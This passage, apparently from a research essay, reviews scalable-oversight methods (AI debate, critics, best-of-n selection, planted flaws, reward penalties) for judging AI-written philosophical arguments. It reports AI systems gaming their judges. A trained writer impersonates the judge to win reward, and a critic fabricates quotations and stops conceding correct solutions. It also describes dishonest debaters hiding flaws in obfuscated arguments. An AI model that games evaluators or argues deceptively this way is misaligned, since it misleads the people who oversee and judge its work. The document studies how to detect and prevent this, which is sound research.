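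Much of this gain may have come from debaters quoting the hidden passage, and the philosopher has no such passage to quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covered a wider range of tasks, including ones where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and found more mixed results. Its tests also involved no training, so they provide little evidence of what debaters would learn if a developer rewarded them for winning.

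Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what makes debate help when no information is hidden from the judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. They compared this with a fairer kind of consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer instead of an assigned one.

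Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objection without checking it. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis about why debate didn't help, since they had only five pairings.

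Both conditions matter to the philosopher. An AI critic will help her most on subjects where its information is better than hers, such as the literature on pig cognition, and least on the moral premises. She also has to test its objections herself, because if she only notes that the model found a problem, she has replaced her judgment with the critic's.

### People judging contested claims

Readers usually already have an opinion on a philosophical question. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, warned that its judges had started with no strong view and that debate might work differently on ethical or political issues. Later experiments have tested the effect of prior beliefs.

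Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges gave a verdict, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single consultant over three rounds, and then gave a second verdict.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose little-known scientific and technological developments as topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They designed the study so that about half the judges would start with a false general belief about the topic. Each person read either a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, or a single copy's argument for one side. The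 two studies involved more than 500 people in total.

| Study | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

Debate did better than consultancy in both studies, but the 16-point gain in the second is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished only about eight points above random guessing. In the COVID-19 study, debate had a clear 15-point advantage over consultancy among people with mainstream views, but its advantage of about 5 points among sceptics could have been chance.

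Consultancy often misled judges there. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. After consultancy, judges had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have had by saying 50% every time. After debate, it was 0.231. So the debates mostly stopped judges from being confidently wrong, much as the second essay does in the pig example.

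Style can still sway the judges of a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use a rhetorical device: jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or an early framing meant to influence how judges took everything after it. Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the side using the device, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to show which devices worked.

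The researchers kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent pointed out the fallacy. These choices make the result weaker evidence against debate than it seems. An opponent who could respond might have reduced the effect or used the same devices.

Moral questions may also have no correct verdict. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that, on questions where people disagree, models were fairly neutral when answering directly but much more likely to take a side when judging or debating. If the philosopher asks a model to judge the two pig essays, she may get a clear winner because she asked for one. She would do better to ask which claims each essay failed to answer.

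### The Arcadia experiment

In most of these tests, nobody selected or trained the arguments to win the judge's approval, which is the pressure that worries the philosopher. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group studying debate, tested whether adding an opponent keeps best-of-n selection from going wrong.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question. Sonnet was instructed not to concede when writing critiques and not to admit a mistake when writing rebuttals. A weaker model then read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

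The researchers then simulated selection on either side by reweighting texts they already had, which let them increase selection on one side without changing the other. To strengthen the critic, they gave more weight to the critiques that lowered the judge's score most. To strengthen the proposer, which wrote the solutions, they gave more weight to solutions that still scored well after the critique. They measured success by whether the selected solution was correct, regardless of the judge's score.

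They used 28 questions that Sonnet could solve only sometimes. The questions were competitive programming problems, ARC puzzles (in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another), and theorems to prove in Lean (a language in which a computer can check proofs).

When the weak judge scored solutions with no critic, stronger selection lowered accuracy on the programming problems even as the judge's approval rose, but it raised accuracy on the ARC puzzles by about 20 points. Without the correct answers, nobody could have known which task the judge was misleading on.

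Adding a critic reduced this gaming of the judge on both programming and Lean. The judge accepted fewer solutions, and the selected ones were more often correct. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and ARC but lowered it on Lean, where it made the judge accept more wrong solutions. Debate also worked better than giving the proposer a similar amount of extra thinking on programming and ARC, but worse on Lean.

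Selecting for stronger critiques made no measurable difference overall. It helped on some programming problems, where a better critic could find an input on which the program failed, and hurt on one where even the best critic couldn't find such an input. The researchers say their samples were too noisy to rule out a small effect.

In one of their examples, a judge correctly rejected a program because of an objection that was itself wrong. The program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. The simplest case that reveals the error is a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a row, for which the formula gives six steps. A weak critique also arrived at six, found no error, and left the judge 59% sure that the program was right. A strong critique put the figure at four, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct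 figure is five, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other. A philosopher who drops an argument after a forceful objection could likewise be right or wrong to do so, and she can't tell which from the force of the objection.

In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added almost nothing, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The philosopher can likewise ask for several opposing essays and consider how well the draft holds up against them overall, instead of looking for the most damaging one.

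Arcadia Alignment lists several limits. Best-of-n selection can't show whether a model would learn a trick that works on every question, as it might in a long RL run. The main judge answered in one word without reasoning, although letting it reason on the programming problems changed little. The debaters couldn't think privately before writing, so critics often listed flaws and then withdrew them, which made the judge doubt the real ones. The group also didn't vary the instructions and used few questions, though 30 more chosen at random gave similar results.

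Philosophical critics can produce counterexamples too. For instance, a critic might cite a vet who hurts a sick dog to treat it, as a counterexample to the claim that harming the innocent is always wrong. But while a programmer can run the failing input, a philosopher has to judge whether the vet's case counts, and a defender of the claim may reply that the treatment serves the dog's interests overall.

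### An opponent with its own reward

Asking a model for a counterargument gives it no stake in the argument's success. A developer can go further and train the critic, rewarding it whenever the judge rejects the original argument. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this with competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is RL in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

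One model learned to solve problems as the writer and to attack the solutions as the critic. A weaker model voted eight times on whether each answer was right. If six votes went to the writer, the writer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the writer soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting text that impersonated it, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

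A gain of two points is small, and the researchers put more weight on the absence of a later fall. That matters in philosophy, where a developer couldn't tell when performance had peaked and stop optimizing there.

In preliminary tests, critics that did not train alongside the writer did no better than having no critic. This seems to conflict with the Arcadia result that an ordinary critic was enough, but the likely explanation is a difference in optimization pressure. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions may not be enough to find a fixed critic's weak spots, while a writer has time to learn them over a long training run. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that a stronger critic may help only under more pressure. If so, a philosopher choosing among a few drafts can ask for objections, but a developer who trains on debates needs an opponent that learns too.

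Having one text attack the other helped. When Kenton and colleagues instead had the judge compare two solutions to the same problem, with no critic, the writer learned to game the judge even faster.

The critic's reward also caused trouble. The standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded anything, because objecting earned it more reward. Some of its objections were fair, such as pointing out a skipped step, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, so the researchers capped them at 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the writer reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable.

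These problems would probably be worse in philosophy. A complaint about the meaning of "harm" may be a quibble or the most important objection to the essay, and a judge would have to decide which. A limit of 150 words would also rule out many serious objections. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones. They say the most critical question is whether their result carries over.

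An individual philosopher can't give a chatbot its own reward, but she can borrow part of the idea. In a separate conversation, she might tell a model only that another essay exists and ask it to refute that essay, so that it isn't criticising something it has just written for her. Then she can pass the objections to the model that wrote the essay for a reply. She should keep the objections short and check any quotation.

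### Arguments too tangled to refute

An opponent can only attack a mistake it can find. After running debates between people, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that neither side can find the flaw, even if the opponent is sure there is one. They called these obfuscated arguments.

A draft might derive the exact moral importance of a pig from 100 claims about brains, behaviour and evolution, one of which is wrong, though nobody knows which. If the judge asks the opponent to name the mistake, she has only a 1% chance of picking the right claim, so she will probably lose. The writer doesn't need to know where the mistake is either, as long as the argument is long enough. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because a sound argument with 100 steps would look the same.

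Michael and colleagues also acknowledged that both debaters' best strategies might lead to arguments too complex for the judge to follow, causing a stalemate. Most philosophy papers are less vulnerable to this because they have only a handful of main premises. But a model can easily write an argument with 100 steps, and training could make such arguments more common if judges found them impressive.

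Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a reply. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover then picks one of those probabilities and labels it too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something the judge can check. The estimator can lower its probabilities because long arguments like this one often contain a mistake, even if it can't find the mistake.

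Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can then win without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). The main assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't make a large difference to the conclusion. The pig argument isn't stable. If it needs all 100 claims, and each is independently 99% likely, the conclusion has a 37% chance of being true, but at 99.5% each, it has a 61% chance. An estimator who can't distinguish 99% from 99.5% can't tell whether the conclusion is probably true.

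The method works best on arguments that don't need every step to hold. It also needs an estimator that is calibrated on moral premises, even though we never find out whether those premises are true.

### Evidence that overlaps

Debate was designed for arguments that work like proofs, in which the conclusion is correct if every step is. Bowkis and colleagues, who are concerned with hidden errors in AI-written research, point out that many important judgments don't have this form. In these judgments, each piece of evidence makes the conclusion somewhat more likely, and the pieces overlap in ways that are hard to measure. A judge who has settled each piece separately still has to work out how to combine them.

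Much of ethics relies on reasons that may not be independent. A draft might offer four reasons to think that pig experiments are wrong: the comparison with an infant, the pig's behaviour when in pain, its likeness to animals people keep as pets, and the reader's horror at a particular laboratory. If each reason is twice as likely to seem compelling when the thesis is true as when it is false, four independent reasons would raise a credence of 50% to 94%. But if all four rest on the same feeling about suffering animals, they amount to little more than one reason, and the credence should be closer to 67%.

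A good opponent would help by pointing out the overlap, but the judge still has to decide how much of the evidence is shared, and debaters could argue about that indefinitely. Bowkis and colleagues also expect experts to keep disagreeing on some of the smaller questions. They think that splitting up a hard question is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but that nobody yet knows how often this is true of the research they have in mind.

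The two sides could also work together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which models jointly reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify, because a contest of persuasion demands too much of the judge. In the pig example, this might reveal that the two essays agree about how much pigs suffer and differ only over whether a small chance of a cure can justify it. The philosopher couldn't verify the answer to that question, but she would know to spend her afternoon on it.

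### Opponents that don't really oppose

The example at the start assumed the model tried equally hard on both sides. If it favors its own thesis, or has learned to write better on one side, it may produce a weak opposing case. Suppose the opposing essay fails half the time whether or not the thesis is true. Then its failure is no evidence for the thesis, and the philosopher's credence should stay at 53%. If she mistakenly believes the model did its best, she will raise it to 69%.

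*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that simple debate assumes both debaters will argue in earnest. There is some evidence against relying on that. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, researchers recorded which side of a subjective question a model preferred to defend before having it debate. Across 145 moral and opinion scenarios and four leading models, debaters were significantly more persuasive when they argued for the position they already held, according to the study's summary, *Are AI debaters more persuasive when they believe what they're arguing?*

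That could be a good sign if models' opinions tend to be right, because then the better-supported side would win more often. But a model that has learned its graders' opinions would also argue best for those, so its debates would favour them. Debaters may also stop disagreeing. Carro and colleagues told theirs to stick to a consistent line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words.

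The philosopher can check whether the opposing case is weak without knowing which view is right. She could ask for the two essays in separate conversations, without saying which view she holds or which essay she will read first. She could then show the defence of pig experiments to someone who defends them and ask whether it is the argument they would have made. If they say it leaves out their main reason, she should give no weight to its failure to convince her.

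A shared blind spot is harder to detect, because neither essay will mention it. Both pig essays might assume that the question is whether the medical benefits outweigh the suffering. A Kantian might object that the benefits are irrelevant, and a historian of medicine might object that most of the experiments never led to a treatment. If the same model wrote both essays, it could easily overlook both objections, and the philosopher would be comparing two answers to the wrong question.

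Using a different model for the opposing side should help, but only with mistakes that the models don't share. The choice of judges matters too. When Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a debate, outnumbered judges on panels of identical models gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. On mixed panels, they gave way more often when they were wrong. In the human experiments, panels that weighted votes by the judges' confidence did best, rising from 46% to 65% accuracy. A philosopher could get a similar mixture by showing the two essays to a Kantian colleague, a utilitarian and a surgeon who trains on pigs, and asking each what both essays leave out.

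## What can questions with known answers tell us about those without?

The philosopher could limit herself to three drafts, ask for probabilities, grade each step separately and request an opposing essay, and still not know whether any of this made her less likely to accept a bad argument about pigs. Researchers can find out only by testing these remedies on questions with known answers. They withhold the answers from evaluators, have them approve or reject arguments under each remedy, and count the mistakes.

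Counting only the bad arguments that readers approve can be misleading. Suppose readers who see an opposing case approve 10 of 100 arguments, including one bad one, while readers who don't see one approve 50, including ten bad ones. Bad arguments make up 10% of approvals with the opposing case and 20% without it. But the readers who saw the opposing case also approved only nine good arguments, compared with 40, so they may just have become more reluctant to approve anything. A fair test measures how many good arguments readers approve as well as how many bad ones, and gives every group the same reading time, since two essays take longer to read than one.

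### Keeping the answer from the evaluators

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that specialists can grade easily but other people can't. Kant, for example, held that we have no duties to animals themselves, only duties to people that concern animals. Kant scholars know this, but an undergraduate might well approve a fluent draft that says Kant defended animal rights. The undergraduate is then in the same position as a philosopher judging an answer to an open question, except that a scholar can check the undergraduate's judgment.

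The simplest measure of a remedy is how much of the gap between undergraduates and scholars it closes. If undergraduates judge 60% of the drafts correctly, scholars 90%, and undergraduates who also read an opposing essay 75%, the essay closes half the gap. Researchers could compute the same figure for undergraduates who see the model's probabilities, and for others who grade the steps without seeing the conclusion. To test best-of-n selection, they could have undergraduates pick from one, four or 16 drafts and let the scholars grade the winners. The weakness of these tests is that scholars have already learned to avoid the undergraduates' mistakes, while perhaps nobody has learned to avoid the mistakes in a new argument about pigs.

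Known answers can also come from research finished after a model's training data ends. Carlsmith suggests holding back recent results in string theory and seeing whether physicists from other fields can reach them with a model's help. Bowkis and colleagues would give an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records of a finished project and compare its progress with that of the people who did the work. The measure is the share of results that the model, or the people using it, got right before seeing them. Researchers could also score the model's stated probabilities with the Brier rule, so this design suits the calibration remedy best.

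In philosophy, the results that appear after a model's training cutoff are usually papers. A model that anticipates an objection published the following year has matched a good philosopher, but the objection may still be wrong. Suitable results also run out quickly, because each new model's training data includes more of them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, which gives more test cases but less information about the strongest systems.

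### Planting the flaws

Carlsmith proposed planting flaws in philosophical arguments and testing whether a remedy helps readers catch the ones they had missed. This test comes closest to the philosopher's problem. Researchers might mix 50 drafts that shift the meaning of "harm" with 50 that use the word consistently. If readers reject 30 of the flawed drafts and 20 of the others, they catch 60% of the flaws with a false-alarm rate of 40%, which is not much better than rejecting drafts at random. The best remedy would widen this 20-point gap the most.

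The same material can show how much selection favours a flaw. If each set of 16 drafts contains one flawed draft, random choice would pick it about 6% of the time. If it wins 30% of the time, readers like the flaw, and selecting their favourite of the 16 makes it nearly five times as common.

Researchers can plant only the flaws they think of, while training reinforces whatever wins the evaluators' approval. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team instruct an AI agent to hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team try to find them with AI help. This would show which errors escape which kinds of review. In philosophy, the drafts that are supposed to be clean may also contain mistakes that the researchers missed, so a reader who rejects one could be right.

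### Checking a cheap evaluator with an expensive one

Redwood Research suggests choosing a training method with a weak evaluation and then testing the winner with a better, more expensive one. The score will usually fall even if nobody has exploited the weak evaluation, because the winner's first score was partly luck. In the earlier example with only bell-curve errors, the philosopher rated her favourite of 16 drafts 3.5 units above average, when it was really 0.9 units above. If a careful panel also rates it 0.9 units above average, ordinary error explains the drop. If the panel rates it only 0.3 units above, as it would on average if one draft in a hundred contained a trick that fools her but not the panel, the drop probably has a worse cause than ordinary error.

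Researchers should compare remedies by the part of the drop that ordinary error doesn't explain. A remedy that leaves a small unexplained drop gives a model little room to game the evaluator. Researchers should also look at the panel's score itself, since a remedy that produces dull, mediocre drafts might show hardly any drop.

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) gives an idea of how much a model and human judges can differ when evaluating philosophy. Drucker and Mahowald started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a game is an activity done for fun". One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, and accepted 32% on average. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as the judge, accepted 60%.

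Everyone accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to the definition of a game. Most of the people rejected children's make-believe with no fixed rules because they didn't consider it a game, but the model accepted it, appealing to what developmental psychologists say. The model was judging counterexamples that another copy of it had written, so some of its leniency may be self-preference. Nobody had trained that copy to please the judge, and such training might have widened the gap between the model's judgments and people's.

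The experiment is also relevant to asking for the opposing case, since a counterexample is a small opposing case. Over 50 rounds with a mixture of models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but the AI judge's ratings of the definitions' accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The judge found 48% of the counterexamples valid at the start and 9% at the end. Since it was more lenient than the people, the true figures are probably lower. After a couple of rounds, most repairs to the definitions answered invalid objections.

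### Varying the quality of oversight

Redwood's larger proposal is for developers to train versions of a model with better or worse feedback, on shorter or longer tasks, and plot how well each version behaves on tasks harder to check than the ones it trained on. They could then extrapolate to tasks that nobody can check.

For arguments, a developer might train four copies of a model on verdicts from undergraduates with ten minutes, graduate students with an hour, specialists with a day and a panel with a month. If the copies with better evaluators do much better on harder questions, the method depends heavily on the evaluator and will probably fail where even the panel is unreliable. If all four do equally well, the method seems to tolerate poor evaluators, which is what Redwood hopes for. A developer could plot performance against evaluator quality for each remedy and prefer the one whose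 performance stays high as the evaluators get worse. Redwood doesn't expect the results to be this clean and thinks developers will have to rely partly on their best guess.

Redwood also warns that in philosophy, even much more effort may not produce a highly accurate answer. If so, a model trained on human judgment may only approximate that judgment, including its errors.

This makes a flat curve hard to interpret. The remedy may work even with poor evaluators, or the panel's month may have produced verdicts hardly better than the undergraduates', in which case all four copies had nearly the same training. An evaluator who puts in more effort may also share the blind spots of one who puts in less, so a small drop between them doesn't prove that the second is reliable. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, pairs of human raters agreed with a kappa of only 0.10 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance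 and 1 is perfect agreement. Before relying on the curve, a developer would need to show that extra effort makes the verdicts more accurate, which requires questions with known answers.

### Parts of philosophy with an answer key

Among questions with known answers, those about formal validity are the easiest to check. "If pigs are persons, experimenting on them is wrong; pigs aren't persons; so experimenting on them isn't wrong" is invalid, because the experiments might be wrong for some other reason. To test directly whether graders can judge reasoning apart from its conclusion, a researcher can write a valid and an invalid argument for the same conclusion and see whether graders overlook the fallacy when they like the conclusion. The formal proofs that Dickens discusses in *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* would make harder examples. A proof checker can't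 check the translation from English, though, so it would miss a shift in the meaning of "harm" there.

Philosophers who disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem still agree about what each decision theory recommends. Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking only the closed box is worth p × $1,000,000 on this theory, and taking both is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The theory therefore recommends one box whenever p is above 50.05%. A model that answers otherwise has made a mistake, whichever theory is true. DTBench, a decision-theory benchmark that Anthropic uses in its index of conceptual reasoning, separates questions that measure capability from those that ask which theory a model favours.

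Arguments later found to rest on a mistake are closer to ordinary philosophy. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic, using an axiom that in effect let any property define a set. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that this leads to a contradiction, because the set of all sets that don't contain themselves would both contain and not contain itself. Frege accepted the point. Researchers could give evaluators Frege's system and see which remedy helps them find the mistake.

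However, today's models have read about Russell's paradox many times, so they would recognise Frege's mistake without having to find it. Redwood suggests that researchers could test a model on past discoveries by training it on data with a very early cutoff. For Frege, that would mean text written before 1902, which may not be enough to train a capable model. Famous refutations are also an unrepresentative sample. Philosophers agreed about Frege's mistake because it led to a formal contradiction, which a loaded premise about pigs will rarely do.

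A formal theory can also supply the known answers. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested models against a theory that represents a debate as a network of arguments that attack or support one another, and calculates from these links how acceptable each argument is. The scores are exact once the network is in place, but someone has to decide which arguments count as attacks.

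### Datasets of philosophical arguments

The largest effort so far uses careful expert opinion in place of an answer key. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Experts rated, among other things, how central each critique's target was to the position and how successfully the critique attacked that target. The approach assumes that people can agree about whether an objection works even when they disagree about the conclusion. An expanded version, LMCA, has 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings, according to Epoch AI, which scores models by how closely their ratings correlate with the experts'.

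Such a dataset can catch a model giving a bad critique a high score. In one example, the argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline. This seems to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is wrong because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones.

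The ratings have weaknesses as an answer key. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the original 951 critiques, while none of the other five raters rated more than 211. She also reviewed her largest disagreements with the strongest AI judges, which may have corrected some mistakes but also let the models influence the ratings. Model-written critiques in the set are disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising style. Even so, the ratings are more considered than a reader's first impression, and the experts discussed their larger disagreements and could add revised ratings.

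Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested a narrower skill. In one task, models were given an excerpt and its conclusion and had to recover the premises. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of their proposed premises that were right with the share of the right premises they found. An AI judge decided which premises matched and agreed only moderately with a human rater, so the models may be better or worse than these scores suggest.

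A developer may want to use such datasets for training as well as testing. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out models' ability to evaluate conceptual arguments, and proposes using the method to develop reward models. But once a model has been trained against that judge, the judge's scores are no longer an independent test of the model. The developer would need other experts, and preferably other kinds of argument, to find out whether the model had improved or had learned to produce what the judge scores highly.

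### Does success on checkable questions carry over?

Bowkis and colleagues describe a circularity that affects all of these tests. A developer trains a model on an easier task she can grade (the training proxy) and hopes its skill will transfer to the task she cares about (the true task). She can't measure the transfer without grading the true task, and if she could do that, she wouldn't need the proxy. A remedy might help undergraduates judge drafts about Kant without helping anyone judge whether a pig's pain matters as much as a person's.

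They see two solutions. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or get better at grading the true task, for example with debate. But debate is one of the remedies that need testing.

The evidence is mixed on whether skill at questions with known answers carries over to questions without them. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, each made up of a version with extended reasoning and one without. The reasoning version judged critiques better in six pairs, worse in three and equally well in one, and the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that the benefit doesn't extend to conceptual questions. But generally stronger models did judge the critiques better. When larger errors were weighted more heavily, GPT-5 made fewer than half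 as many ranking errors as random ratings would. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may use their reasoning better.

Some people expect that RL on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will eventually make models skilled at tasks that can't be checked, and point to how well models already write. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can reliably tell good writing from bad, so models probably learned to write well from feedback on writing or on similar tasks. Their skill at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the feedback is unreliable.

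Bentham's Bulldog describes a more optimistic plan from Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason by different rules, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would then trust the philosophical answers of whichever system did best in mathematics, science and forecasting. Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning may not be enough if a system starts with the wrong moral intuitions. Two systems could give identical forecasts and proofs while one counts a pig's pain fully and the other hardly at all, and developers could not use the test to choose between them.

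Testing the remedies in several checkable fields would help somewhat. If the opposing case beat the others in mathematics, law, history and the interpretation of Kant, we could reasonably expect it to help with the pigs too. But rankings can change between fields. In the Arcadia experiment, letting the writer reply to its critic raised accuracy on programming problems and lowered it on formal proofs, even though both have exact answers.

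### Penalizing convincing falsehoods

A developer could also use checkable questions to train a model against persuading people of falsehoods. The model would lose reward whenever an evaluator approved one of its arguments that was provably wrong. The aim is an unusually accurate model that is also unusually bad at convincing people of falsehoods. The table compares one version of this reward with two simpler ones.

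| Argument | Reward for approval | Reward for correctness | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the evaluator approves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, and the evaluator rejects it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the evaluator approves | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, and the evaluator rejects it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model rewarded only for correctness gets the same reward for a wrong argument whether it fools everyone or nobody. Suppose the model gains 1 point for persuading the evaluator with a right argument and loses 1 point for persuading it with a wrong one. If the model estimates that its argument has a probability p of being right, persuading the evaluator gains it p − (1 − p) points on average. That is positive only when p is above 50%, so the model does best to be convincing when it is probably right and unconvincing when it is probably wrong. A penalty of 3 points would raise the threshold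 to 75%.

This proposal is a sketch, and its author doubts that it would work, for the same reasons that RL in general may not be enough to make AI systems behave as people intend. The author is also unsure whether the method would reduce risk or increase it. One concern is that a model can avoid fooling evaluators only by learning what fools them, and it could use that knowledge to fool them on questions without a penalty.

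If a model is still rewarded when evaluators approve its philosophical essays, the penalty for proven falsehoods has to deter the many that are never proved false. Redwood suggests punishing some bad behaviour heavily when developers can catch it only a small fraction of the time. Suppose a checker can prove 10% of false arguments wrong, and the model can't tell which. If an approved argument earns 1 point unless it is proved false, the penalty has to exceed 9 points for false arguments to lose points on average. If the checker catches only 1%, the penalty has to exceed 99 points. No penalty can deter the model from using a false moral premise that nobody can prove false. The model can also usually tell a theorem from a philosophical essay, and may learn to be careful only with theorems.

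The method could therefore help with philosophy only if the model acquired a general aversion to misleading people. Narrow training can spread bad traits in this way. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on insecure code became notably misaligned. But developers can't easily choose which traits a model picks up from training. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes training four models to avoid risk. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and conceptual reasoning changed little, but all four also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended effect.

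Researchers could test whether the habit carries over to philosophy by applying the penalty in mathematics and programming, then having undergraduates judge the model's arguments on questions about Kant that scholars can answer. If it does carry over, the undergraduates should approve fewer of the wrong arguments than before and about as many of the right ones. If approval of both fell equally, the model would only have become less persuasive.
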